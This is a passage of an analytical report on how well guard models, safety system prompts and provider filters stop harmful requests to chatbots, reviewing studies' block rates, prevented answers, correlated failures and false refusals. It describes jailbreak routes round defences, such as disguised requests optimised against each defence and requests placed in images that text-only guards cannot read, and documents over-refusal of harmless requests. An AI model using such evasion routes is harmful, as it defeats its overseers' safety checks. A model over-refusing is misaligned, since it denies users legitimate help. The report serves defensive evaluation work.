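The study's most striking result, the guard's reduction from 74% to 3%, comes from disguised requests, each rewritten by a search program to get past the particular defence being tested. The refusal prompt made no difference on these requests, but on plain requests it left only three harmful answers, while the guard left none.

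These differences also involve few requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed pool three runs and count 300 attempts for each defence, but the plain requests were identical in every run and gave the same results, so there are only 100 separate results. A paired test on those 100 gives a p-value of about .016 for the guard against no defence, which is good evidence that the guard helped. The p-value is at least .125 for the refusal prompt against no defence, and .25 for the guard against the prompt. Treating the 300 attempts as independent would give a p-value of about .004 for the guard against the prompt and wrongly suggest that the guard was clearly better on plain requests.

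The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the plain requests and the early-layer probe blocked 21. Three harmful answers remained with either probe, because Vicuna would have refused most of the other requests anyway.

The refusal prompt did worst on harmless requests. Compared with no defence, it prevented four harmful answers but left 31 more harmless requests unanswered. The guard prevented seven harmful answers and left 18 more harmless requests unanswered. The gap was much wider on 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, which sound more dangerous. Vicuna failed to answer 16% of these without any defence, 35% with the guard and 86% with the refusal prompt. This prompt seems unusually blunt, and a more careful one might have done much better.

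Combining defences can also produce refusals that none of them causes alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the refusal prompt, the guard, both probes and three other defences together. The combined system left 83 of the 100 harmless JailbreakBench requests unanswered, including 23 that the model answered when each defence ran separately. They attribute this to the refusal prompt and one other defence, which change what the chat model generates instead of only blocking requests. A developer who adds a guardrail to an existing system prompt should therefore test the combination rather than add up separate results.

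Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the study on Llama 2, but they report only block rates for plain requests. The guard again blocked 98 of 100, as expected, because it classified the same text without using the chat model. Llama 2 refused half of the harmless JailbreakBench requests without any added defence, so it is a poor substitute for a current model, which would refuse far fewer.

### Varying the prompt and the filter together

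Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, varied both the system prompt and an output filter on Mistral-7B to find out how they work together. Four short safety instructions, two against jailbreaks and two against malware, could each be on or off, and the filter had three settings, giving 48 combinations. Abdulkadir tested them on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. The malware requests are the closest to direct harmful requests, although they come from a set of adversarial prompts.

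The filter was a classifier that read the request and the finished answer together. If it put the probability of harm above a threshold, it replaced the answer with a fixed refusal. The "mild" filter had a threshold of .5 and the "strict" one .8, so the strict filter replaced fewer answers despite its name. The table shows the ASR on malware requests for some of the combinations.

| Safety instructions | No filter | Threshold .5 ("mild") | Threshold .8 ("strict") |
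|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 44% | 38% |
| Both against jailbreaks | 46% | 38% | 48% |
| One against jailbreaks, both against malware | 60% | 48% | 54% |
| All four | 50% | 40% | 44% |

Abdulkadir concludes that filtering meaningfully reduces successful attacks, citing the drop from 48% to 38% with no safety instructions. That drop is a difference of five requests, and the 95% interval around the 48% runs from about 35% to 61%, which includes every figure in the table. In the first row, the .5 threshold also appears to leave more harmful answers in place than the .8 threshold. This could not happen if both filtered the same answers, because the .5 threshold would replace everything that the .8 threshold does and more. Mistral probably generated new answers for each setting.

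A more serious problem with the scoring is that Abdulkadir used the same classifier to filter the answers and to judge the final replies. If the judge also counted replies as harmful from a probability of .5, the mild filter had already replaced every answer that the judge would have rated harmful. The ASR should then have been close to zero, but it was 44%. Perhaps the classifier reacted to the malware request and rated even the fixed refusal as harmful, or perhaps the scoring used the answers from before the filter replaced them. Either way, the figures do not show how often a user would have received harmful help.

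Another reason to distrust the classifier is that it rated 42% of Mistral's replies to the harmless prompts as harmful when there was no filter and no safety instructions. Abdulkadir acknowledges that a classifier used for both jobs has the same blind spots in each, and that 50 prompts per set leave wide margins of error.

The design would still be useful with a separate judge and fewer combinations. Abdulkadir collected 2,400 replies to malware requests across the 48 combinations. The same number of replies could have covered 600 requests for each of the four set-ups the bank needs.

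### NVIDIA's tests of its own framework

NVIDIA has published two tests of NeMo Guardrails that start with a simple set-up and add one defence at a time. The earlier test, from December 2023, used a program that scans language models for weaknesses. *llm vulnerability scanning* lists four set-ups: the bare model, the model with general instructions, the same model with dialog rails added, and finally with self-checks on requests and answers added as well. In an article in Japanese, NVIDIA notes that the general instructions alone greatly improved the results in a category of tests that try to make the model produce malicious content, so much of the improvement in that category came from text that a developer could write without the framework.

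The later test, in NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, used Llama 3.1 70B as a company chatbot and 215 conversations that NVIDIA had assembled itself. It reports the share of policy violations that each set-up detected:

| Set-up | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|
| System instruction only | 75% |
| With content-safety checks on requests and answers | 83% |
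| With jailbreak detection added | 89.1% |
| With topic control added | 98.9% |

NVIDIA labels the first row "No guardrails", but that row includes a system instruction, so the test measures what NeMo's checks add to a prompt, not what the prompt adds to the bare model. The total gain of about 24 percentage points is much larger than any gain in zihaoliu's test of direct requests, but the largest single step came from topic control, which keeps a chatbot to its intended subjects. A system prompt that fails to stop the bank's assistant from discussing football may still stop it from writing phishing messages.

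The content-safety checks, which are the most relevant to direct harmful requests, added eight points, or at most about 17 of the 215 conversations. NVIDIA does not report results for harmful requests separately. Llama 3.1 is also an older model, and a newer one might have detected more violations with the system instruction alone.

In *GuardianAgentBench*, the test of AI agents mentioned earlier, the researchers' own guardrail also beat safety instructions on all six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which the instructions had helped most. The guardrail raised scores by 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2).

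That result doesn't easily apply to chat models. An agent can fail by using a tool carelessly while carrying out a reasonable request, and a separate check on its actions may catch the mistake. Answering a direct harmful request is a different kind of mistake. Even with agents, the guardrail turned only 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes.

### Language models as moderators

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* compares commercial guardrails with language models under different system prompts. These prompts told the models to act as content moderators and say whether a user's query violated a policy. No model had to refuse a request while trying to help a user, so the scores do not measure how well a safety system prompt protects a chat model or whether it could replace a guardrail. They are better evidence about checks like NeMo's self-check, which also relies on a language model's verdict.

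The researchers wrote three versions of the moderator prompt. The short one listed ten categories of violation, the detailed one added definitions and examples, and the longest also included an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives F1 scores for the first two on SAGE, a set of machine-written attacks, and PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Moderator | SAGE, short prompt | SAGE, detailed prompt | PHTest, short prompt | PHTest, detailed prompt |
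|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .940 | .972 | .975 | .962 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .925 | .967 | .963 | .957 |
| Mistral Large | .961 | .978 | .951 | .882 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .982 | .987 | .873 | .867 |

With the detailed prompt, all four models did better on the attacks and worse on the harmless prompts. A lower criterion (c) would produce this pattern, and Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same pattern when they gave chat models more detailed safety instructions.

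NeMo Guardrails, with GPT-4o mini making its decisions, scored .978 on SAGE, close to the scores of the general models with the detailed prompt. Guardrails AI scored .600. If SAGE contains only harmful prompts, that score means it caught about 43% of them. In zihaoliu's test, the set-up named Guardrails AI stopped all 110 direct requests. The difficulty of the prompts may explain some of this difference, but the set-ups also differed. In zihaoliu's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the "is_safe" field and could also refuse by itself, whereas in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails*, Guardrails AI had no chat model behind it to refuse what it missed.

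Microsoft's Azure filter scored 1.000 on PHTest but .010 on SAGE, so it apparently flagged almost nothing in either set. A different configuration might have caught far more, since the same filter scored .816 on a set of prompt injections.

All five researchers work at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells one of the guardrails in the test. They also helped create SAGE, although Enkrypt's product scored only .904 there, behind NeMo and all four general models. The product did best on a set of very long jailbreak prompts, scoring 1.000, while Llama Guard scored .494 and the best general model .769. The researchers built that set for this study to target many guardrails' limits on text length.

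## How many blocked requests the model would have refused anyway

A guardrail can block almost every harmful request in a test and still prevent few harmful answers. In the layered-safeguards study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the guard model blocked 98 of 100 plain requests, but Vicuna gave harmful answers to only seven of them without the guard. At least 91 of the blocked requests would therefore not have received a harmful answer anyway.

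### Two ways to credit a guardrail

In an earlier example, the bank sent 1,000 direct harmful requests to a model that gave harmful answers to 50 of them, then added a guard that blocked 900. Suppose the model refuses the other 950, and the guard's misses are unrelated to the model's failures. Each request then falls into one of four groups.

| | Model alone answers | Model alone refuses | Total |
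|---|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Guard passes | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Guard's share is the guardrail's part of all the requests that either the guardrail or the model stopped:

guard's share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + the model's own refusals)

The guard's share of refusals is 900 / (900 + 95), or about 90%. Prevented answers are the harmful requests that the model answers without the guardrail but that get no answer with it, and the top left cell shows 45 of them. The bank could truthfully report that the guard produced 90% of the refusals, although only 45 of the guard's 900 blocks (5%) kept harmful help from a user.

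The two measures differ so much because the input check runs before the model. The model never receives the 855 blocked requests that it would have refused, so they all count as stopped by the guard. If the same guard instead checked the model's answers, ignoring refusals, and reached the same verdicts, the model would refuse 950 requests and the guard would block 45. The guard's share would fall to about 5%, but the same five harmful answers would still reach users.

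A tester can calculate the share of requests a guardrail blocks from a single run with the guardrail on. Counting how many of those requests the model would otherwise have answered also requires a run with the guardrail off, which many published tests leave out.

### One guard, three shares

The percentages in the title of *0%, 45%, or 99%* are the guard's share under three conditions. Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, two open-weight models that accept text and images, and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition. They counted blocks by exact matching, as described earlier, and used a judge to identify the models' own refusals.

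WildGuard reads only text, so it blocked nothing when the harmful request appeared as ordinary writing inside an image and the accompanying text only told the model to answer the question shown there. Every refusal came from the model, so the guard's share of refusals was 0%.

The share was 41% to 45% when the testers disguised the request as a programming exercise or a logic problem. WildGuard checked the disguised text and blocked 28 to 30 requests, and the models refused another 34 to 44. WildGuard's blocks lowered the ASR by only 9 to 20 percentage points, so some of the blocked requests would not have led to a harmful answer.

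For the 99% result, the model received the disguised request, but the testers gave WildGuard the original. WildGuard blocked 98 requests and left the model about one to refuse. A deployed guard could not do this with a disguised request, because the defender never has the original. With a direct request, the user types the original, so a share close to 100% is normal for a good input check. Such a share is not evidence that the model would have complied without the check.

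A total count of refusals can hide whether the guard or the model refused. When the requests were inside images, InternVL3 appeared almost equally safe behind a guard that reads images (100 refusals out of 100) and behind one that reads only text (91 out of 100). But the image-reading guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals, and the text-only guard produced none of the 91.

### The same blocks in front of three models

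Zhang and colleagues also tested three guards on 100 harmful requests sent as undisguised plain text. WildGuard blocked all 100, Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, and GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images as well as text, blocked 99. These counts were the same for every chat model. The table shows the ASR for each combination of guard and chat model.

| Chat model | No guard | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | GuardReasoner-VL |
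|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Pixtral-12B | 45% | 0% | 9% | 1% |

WildGuard's share was 100% with all three models because it left nothing for them to refuse. It prevented three harmful answers with Qwen3-VL, five with InternVL3 and 45 with Pixtral. Llama Guard 3's share was similar for InternVL3 (84%) and Pixtral (89%), but it lowered Pixtral's ASR by 36 points and left InternVL3's unchanged.

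A guard can help even more when the model is weak and the guard can read the request. When the same requests were placed inside images, Pixtral's ASR was 60% without a guard and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. With the two text-only guards, the ASR was 59% and 61%.

These results also mean that a guard's log cannot show how much protection the guard gives. An input check that reads only the request gives the same verdict whichever model is behind it. If the bank replaced Pixtral with InternVL3, Llama Guard 3 would still block the same 81 requests, but with almost no benefit.

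### A weak model: the Jev study

Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested their guard, Jev, in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that answered most harmful requests without a guard. Their counts are enough to calculate how many answers Jev prevented on each test set.

| Test set | Answered without Jev | Answered with Jev | Prevented answers | Jev's blocks | Blocks that prevented an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
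| AdvBench (520) | 349 | 2 | 347 | 517 | 67% |
| XSTest, unsafe (200) | 178 | 15 | 163 | 181 | 90% |
| Both (720) | 527 | 17 | 510 | 698 | 73% |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives an exact count here, because Cognetti and Krishnamachari generated one reply to each request and reused it for every set-up. In most tests the model writes new replies for each run, so it may refuse a request with the guard off but answer it with the guard on. Subtraction then gives only the net change.

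The model would have refused the remaining 188 blocked requests anyway. Of the 22 requests that got past Jev, the model answered 17 and refused five, so Jev stopped 698 of the 703 requests that were either blocked or refused, or 99%. WildGuard's share in front of InternVL3 was almost the same, but only 5% of its blocks there prevented a harmful answer.

With the rough correction described earlier for harmless replies counted as answers, Jev prevented about 430 harmful answers rather than 510. The choice of model matters more than this correction. Alibaba uses the name Qwen2.5-1.5B for the pretrained version and publishes a chat-tuned version separately. If the researchers used the pretrained version, it had no refusal training, and few developers would use it in a public product.

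In zihaoliu's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, adding a framework to the system prompt could have changed at most two of the 110 outcomes, even if it had blocked every request.

When a guard blocks nearly every harmful request, the share of its blocks that prevent an answer is about equal to the share of requests the model would answer without the guard. That share of blocks was 3% for WildGuard with Qwen3-VL, 7% for the guard model with Vicuna, 45% for WildGuard with Pixtral and 73% for Jev with Qwen2.5. It would be about 3% to 5% for Anthropic's recent models with no system prompt.

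Blocking a request that the model would have refused can still be useful. The model may refuse a request once and answer it on a later attempt, as Llama 2 did in the repeated tests described earlier, whereas a deterministic guard that blocks it once will block it every time. A test with one attempt per request can therefore understate how much a guard helps against a persistent user. The guard also keeps working if later fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals.

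### Guards often miss what the model answers

The bank's table assumes that the guard is equally likely to catch a request whether the model would answer it or refuse it. Karne (2026) tested this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using 647 harmful requests from three public sets. Each request had three versions. Usually one was the original, and a language model wrote the others. The indirect version only implied its aim, the direct version stated it in neutral words, and the blunt version also spelled out the harmful intent.

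Google's Gemma 4 31B received every version eight times with no system prompt. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 71 of the direct versions (11%) and 12 of the blunt ones (2%). It answered 340 of the indirect versions, which fall outside the definition of a direct harmful request.

Karne then gave the requests to four guards, with each guard's threshold set to flag 1% of a large sample of harmless chat messages. The table shows the results for the direct versions.

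| Guard | All requests flagged | Flagged, of 576 that Gemma never answered | Flagged, of 71 that Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 83% | 35% |
| Qwen3Guard | 89% | 91% | 69% |
| WildGuard | 88% | 89% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 74% | 78% | 39% |

All four guards did worse on the 71 requests that Gemma answered in at least one of its eight attempts, which are the only ones where a block could help. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 500 requests, but only about 25 of them were among the 71. At least 90% of the requests each guard flagged were ones that Gemma never answered.

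If the guards' misses had been unrelated to Gemma's failures, Llama Guard 3 would have let through about 16 of the 71 requests and WildGuard about nine. Llama Guard 3 actually let through about 46 and WildGuard about 19, so a developer who relied on the overall rates would expect much more protection than the guards gave.

The guards showed the same gap on the blunt versions, where they flagged between 42% and 75% of the requests that Gemma answered, but Gemma answered only 12. The line between direct and blunt wording is also uncertain, because human annotators often disagreed with the intended order. Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, which answered 114 direct and 27 blunt requests, and the gaps were generally a little smaller.

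Karne's explanation is that guards and chat models both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's internal activity to resemble its activity for blunt wording, without changing the text. The guard then flagged all of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%. A change derived only from harmless requests raised the figure to 96%, so bluntness alone was enough to change the verdict.

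This experiment used one guard and indirect requests, so it is weaker evidence about direct ones. Another possibility is that the 71 direct requests were milder or more ambiguous than the rest, which would make them harder for both the guard and the model. The shortfall in protection would be the same either way.

### When the guard and the model fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula that shows how much overlapping failures matter. Let p₁ be the share of harmful requests that the guard misses, p₂ the share that the model answers harmfully without the guard, and r the correlation between the two kinds of failure. The ASR of the guard and model together is:

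ASR₁₂ = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

When r is 0, the failures are unrelated and the formula reduces to the product of the two rates. When r is positive, the guard tends to miss the same requests that the model answers.

The bank's guard misses 10% of requests and its model answers 5%, so p₁ is .10, p₂ is .05 and the square root is about .065. The table shows the outcome for 1,000 requests.

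| Correlation (r) | Calculation | Harmful answers with the guard | Prevented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .005 + 0 | 5 | 45 |
| .5 | .005 + .5 × .065 | 38 | 12 |

The guard blocks 900 requests in both rows, but at r = .5 it prevents only about a quarter as many harmful answers. The correlation in this example cannot exceed about .69, because the guard misses 100 requests and the model would answer only 50. At that maximum, all 50 harmful answers get through.

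The published counts give an r of about .15 with WildGuard and .35 with Llama Guard 3 on Karne's direct requests. For Jev and Qwen2.5-1.5B, r is about .02, so the simple multiplication works well there.

Llama Guard 3 shows the clearest contrast between models in Zhang and colleagues' test because it let 19 requests through to each one. Pixtral gave harmful answers to nine of the 19, about as many as expected if the guard's failures and the model's were unrelated (r ≈ .02). InternVL3 gave harmful answers to five when only one would be expected, and r was .47, the highest value possible at those failure rates.

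Five answers are too few to establish a rule, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A weak model answers many blatant requests, which a guard catches easily, while a strong model refuses those and fails mainly on borderline requests, which a guard is also more likely to miss. A guard would then add less to a strong model, because there would be fewer harmful answers to prevent and each would be harder to catch.

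Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the formula applies only when both defences judge the same input, so it suits a check that either blocks a request or passes it on unchanged. A system prompt changes what the model receives, so the bank would have to measure p₂ again after adding one. When they tested the full combination of defences on disguised requests, estimates built from separate measurements were too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

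A high correlation also doesn't prove that two defences share a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed optimised disguised prompts separately against each defence and compared which harmful requests succeeded. The correlations ranged from .49 to .65 for pairs that did not include the guard model. Two runs of the same attack against Vicuna with no defence had a correlation of .62, so most of the overlap could have occurred because some requests are easier to get answered.

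### What Unit 42's platform study separates

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* comes closer than most published tests to separating what the filter blocks from what the model refuses. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, tested the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms before 10 March 2025. It used the same chat model on each platform and set every filter to its strictest level. The 123 harmful prompts were jailbreaks that had succeeded in earlier tests, so the results are only indirect evidence about harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

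For output filters, the study does separate the prompts the model refused from those it answered. With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the 123 prompts on every platform. The output filters on the three platforms then blocked nine, 13 and eight of the remaining 14 responses. Unit 42 counts all 14 as harmful, so each block prevented a harmful answer.

Unit 42 reports how many prompts each platform's input filter blocked (65, 112 and 114), but not how many of those were among the 109 that the model refused. No input filter could have prevented more than 14 harmful answers. On the third platform, at least 100 of the 114 blocks must have duplicated a refusal, and at least five must have prevented a harmful answer, since the model refused only 109 prompts. The second platform's filter prevented between three and 14 harmful answers, and the first platform's between zero and 14.

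Another result suggests the true figures are near the top of those ranges. No prompt that got past the input filters on the second and third platforms led to a harmful answer, but five did on the first. If the model behaved the same way in both experiments, the filters prevented all 14 harmful answers on the second and third platforms and up to nine on the first. The first platform's figure is less certain because Unit 42 reports 65 blocks in one place and 51 misses in another, which add up to 116 prompts instead of 123.

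The third platform is also a real example of how much the order of the checks affects the guard's share. Its input filter blocked 114 prompts and left at most nine for the model to refuse, a share of at least 93%. Its output filter, which ran after the model, had a share of 7%.

### A test with four set-ups

Comparing the four set-ups proposed earlier, with the system prompt and the guardrail each on or off, shows what each defence adds to the other. The table gives invented results for the bank's 1,000 requests, this time with a provider filter that stops some of them.

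| Set-up | Guard blocks | Provider filter blocks | Model refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0 | 20 | 930 | 50 |
| System prompt only | 0 | 20 | 960 | 20 |
| Guard only | 900 | 2 | 93 | 5 |
| Both | 900 | 2 | 94 | 4 |

The guard prevents 45 harmful answers if the bank has no safety prompt, but only 16 more if it already has one. The prompt prevents 30 without the guard and one more with it. Together they prevent 46, fewer than the 75 their separate effects add up to. There is no single correct way to divide those 46 between the prompt and the guard. If the bank already uses the prompt, 16 is the relevant figure for deciding whether to buy the guard.

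The provider filter stops 20 requests in each of the first two rows but only two in each of the others, where the guard blocks the other 18 before they reach the provider. A tester who did not record the filter's blocks separately would attribute all 20 to the model's training in the first row, and 18 of them to the guard in the third.

The log should therefore record whether the guardrail, the provider filter, the model or an error stopped each request, using the signals described earlier. A tester without access to the logs may be able to infer this from the system's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan that used status codes, timing and writing style to tell guardrail blocks from model refusals, with an average F1 of .98.

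The bank can test all four set-ups without four complete runs. An input check that reads only the request gives the same verdict with the system prompt on or off, so the bank can record one verdict for each request, collect the model's replies with and without the prompt, and combine the results afterwards, much as Cognetti and Krishnamachari did with their saved replies. That takes 2,000 replies and 1,000 verdicts.

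This should work for NeMo's self-check, because its checking call does not include the general instructions. It does not work for the "is_safe" set-up, where the verdict and the answer come from the same call. An output check has to run on both sets of replies. The bank should still send a smaller sample through the complete system, because saved replies would not show a timeout or a validator that only logs failures.

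Two precautions help to keep chance and outside changes from being mistaken for an effect of the guard. Running the set-up with no added defence twice shows how many outcomes differ between identical runs. Mixing requests from the different set-ups, instead of finishing one set-up before starting the next, spreads any change in the provider's filters, or in how it treats the account, across all the set-ups.

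The bank needs more requests when the model rarely answers them, because the guard then has few harmful answers to prevent. As in the earlier calculation, a statistically significant result requires at least six changed outcomes, all in the guard's favour. If the model answers 4% of direct requests, about 200 requests give an 80% chance of reaching six with a guard that catches every request the model would answer. With a guard that catches 73% of them, as WildGuard did for Gemma, the bank needs about 270 requests for the same chance.

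## False refusals, delay and cost

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) therefore argues that a fall in attack success means nothing until we know how many harmless requests the defence refuses. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) compared guards for models that accept images and text, and found that QGuard let no harmful answers through because it blocked everything, including every harmless request. It still had an F1 of .667, ahead of another guard at .449. A guard that blocks everything gets .667 when half the prompts are harmful, because it catches every harmful prompt and half of its blocks are correct.

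False refusal rates also need a baseline from the model without the defence, because the model itself causes some false refusals. One model in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* refused 32% of harmless prompts that sounded risky, both with and without the defence, so the defence did not cause the high rate.

### The costs in zihaoliu's test

The comparison by zihaoliu included harmless prompts meant to trigger simple filters, such as a question about how to kill a zombie process in Linux. The table shows false refusals on these prompts, and token use and delay across the whole test. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers charge for.

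| Set-up | False refusals | Tokens per request | Median delay, compared with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0 | 656 | – |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0 of 241 | 1,084 | 443 ms longer |
| Guardrails AI | 6 (2.5%) | not measured | 261 ms shorter |

With no false refusals in 241 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (a one-sided 95% limit). To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false refusals. The six false refusals by Guardrails AI are somewhat firmer evidence of a difference. If every set-up received the same prompts, all six differences were false refusals by Guardrails AI, which gives a p-value of about .03.

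NeMo's clean result is partly due to its policy, which makes exceptions for educational questions and for words with a second, harmless meaning. These exceptions cover much of the test set. NVIDIA's longer sample policy might well have blocked a question about a database command.

The system prompt's clean result may not carry over to other prompts and models either. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that stricter wording mainly makes a model more likely to refuse, and the blunt prompt that Alotaibi and Ahmed gave Vicuna caused many false refusals.

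### How the "is_safe" field turns doubt into a block

zihaoliu attributes the six false refusals to the forced choice in this field. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant how criminals fake a caller's number. In an ordinary reply, a model with slight doubts can explain the trick in general terms and add a warning, or ask why the customer wants to know. The field leaves no room for either. If the doubt tips the model towards "false", the system blocks the whole response, just as it would for a request that the model was certain about.

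This explanation is plausible, but the test did not include a version without the field for comparison. A developer could test the explanation by adding a third value, "unsure", that leads to a clarifying question. If the false refusals disappear and the harmful requests still get "false", the forced choice probably caused the false refusals.

### Tokens and delay

NeMo's extra checks added 428 tokens per request, an increase of 65%. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, this would add about $2,140 per million requests. The overhead could be higher on ordinary traffic, because many of the test prompts were attacks that NeMo stopped after the first call.

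The overall increase in median delay of 443 ms (6.8%) was not statistically significant (p = .13), but the effect differed by type of request. NeMo was slightly faster on direct attacks, at 1,638 ms compared with 1,756 ms, because it stopped the request before the main model began to write. It was about 600 to 960 ms slower on harmless requests.

Most users would notice only the slowdown. If we treat these figures as averages, NeMo would shorten the average wait only if more than about five in six requests were direct attacks. The test by zihaoliu also left long pauses between requests, so it did not measure the effect of heavy traffic. A busy service making three calls per request would reach the provider's call limit sooner, and the delays would probably grow.

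### A million requests

Half of the prompts in the test were attacks, but according to zihaoliu, over 99% of real traffic is harmless. Suppose the bank's assistant receives a million requests, of which 1% are harmful. With only a system prompt, it answers 180 (1.8%) of the 10,000 harmful requests. A framework that prevents all 180 of those answers but has a false refusal rate of 2.5% also blocks 24,750 of the 990,000 harmless requests, or about 138 for every harmful answer it prevents.

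More generally, let h be the harmful share of traffic, f the false refusal rate that the guardrail adds, and g the share of harmful requests for which it prevents an answer. Then:

harmless requests blocked per prevented answer = (1 − h) × f / (h × g)

The table keeps f at 2.5% and assumes that the guardrail stops every harmful request the model would have answered, so g depends only on the model.

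| Harmful share of traffic | Harmful requests the model would answer | Prevented answers | Harmless requests blocked | Blocked per prevented answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 | 24,975 | 1,387.5 |
| 1% | 1.8% | 180 | 24,750 | 137.5 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1,800 | 22,500 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 500 | 24,750 | 49.5 |
| 1% | 45% | 4,500 | 24,750 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 45% | 45,000 | 22,500 | 0.5 |

Pixtral answered 45% of the harmful requests in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. With a model that answers this many, the guardrail stops more harmful answers than harmless requests once about 5% of traffic is harmful. With a model that answers only 1.8%, the harmful share would have to exceed 58%, which is hard to imagine outside a deliberate attack.

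False refusals and harmful answers are rarely equally serious, so one false refusal per prevented harmful answer is only a natural reference point. A bank might accept annoying 137 customers to prevent one convincing phishing message, but not one rude joke. Almost any number of false refusals would be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon. The ratio measures how many false refusals occur for each harmful answer prevented, and the bank still has to judge whether preventing that answer justifies them.

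The example also relies on two rough figures. The 1.8% gap comes from two requests and could be chance. The 2.5% false refusal rate comes from prompts that sound dangerous, which most of a bank's customers would not send. At a false refusal rate of 0.5%, the guardrail in the main example would block 27.5 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevented.

### Which harmless requests

A false refusal rate depends heavily on the harmless prompts in the test. In *PGuard* (2026), a study from Alibaba, five separate guard models flagged between 0.2% and 0.6% of requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, but between 5.5% and 15.0% of those from WildChat, which holds real conversations with chatbots. The study treats the WildChat conversations as harmless, so the true error rate is lower if any of the flagged ones were harmful.

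Results can differ widely even on prompts from the same source. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.2%). The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested raised the share of unanswered OR-Bench prompts from 16% to 35%. That guard also checked the answers, and the samples were different, but a developer's estimate of false refusals would depend heavily on which figure they looked up. The bank's own logs are a better source of harmless requests, provided someone reads the flagged ones to see which are harmless.

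### A medical test

Medicine is a hard case for a guard because doctors and patients have good reasons to ask about overdoses and poisons. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, assembled 1,100 harmful medical queries and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam. Some of the harmful queries are direct requests, while others use fiction or a professional pretext. The false refusal rates in the paper's main results don't match those in an appendix.

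| Guard | Harmful queries blocked | Harmless blocked, main results | Harmless blocked, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% | – |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

According to the appendix, ShieldGemma strikes a much better balance than Llama Guard, which is true if its false-refusal rate is 1.3% but doubtful if it is 5.3%. ShieldGemma's count of blocked harmful queries, 1,044 out of 1,100, also comes to 94.9%, not 98.5%. It is safer to conclude only that the three guard models caught nearly all the harmful queries but blocked several percent of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's service missed more than half of the harmful queries but blocked almost no harmless ones. Exam questions probably differ a lot from a worried patient's message, so the rates in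 a clinic could be quite different.

Li and colleagues then put the guards in front of chat models. They measured the share of unsafe answers and a "safe helpfulness" score, which is higher when replies omit harmful detail but still offer useful guidance. Llama 3.1 8B refuses most of the harmful queries by itself, while OpenBioLLM-8B, a model trained on medical text, answers most of them.

| Chat model | Guard | Unsafe answers | Safe helpfulness (out of 100) |
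|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 1.6% | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenAI's moderation service | 1.6% | 50.8 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | None | 61.8% | 37.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama Guard | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | OpenAI's moderation service | 34.0% | 19.7 |

Llama Guard blocked 1,085 queries to each model, which prevented about 680 unsafe answers from OpenBioLLM and about 17 from Llama 3.1. OpenAI's service blocked 506 queries to Llama 3.1 but did not change the rate of unsafe answers, so the model was apparently already handling those queries safely.

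Safe helpfulness drops sharply because a block that offers no further help scores zero. The drop follows from the scoring rule, but users also lose useful help. Someone who asks about a lethal dose may be in danger. Llama 3.1 would often have declined to give the details and pointed them to help, while the guard's fixed message offers none. False refusal rates don't include this loss because they count blocking these queries as correct. Developers can recover part of it by writing a separate message for each category of harm, since many guard models report the category.

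The study did not test a safety system prompt, so it cannot show whether one would have made OpenBioLLM safer while keeping more of the useful guidance.

### Checking the request or the answer

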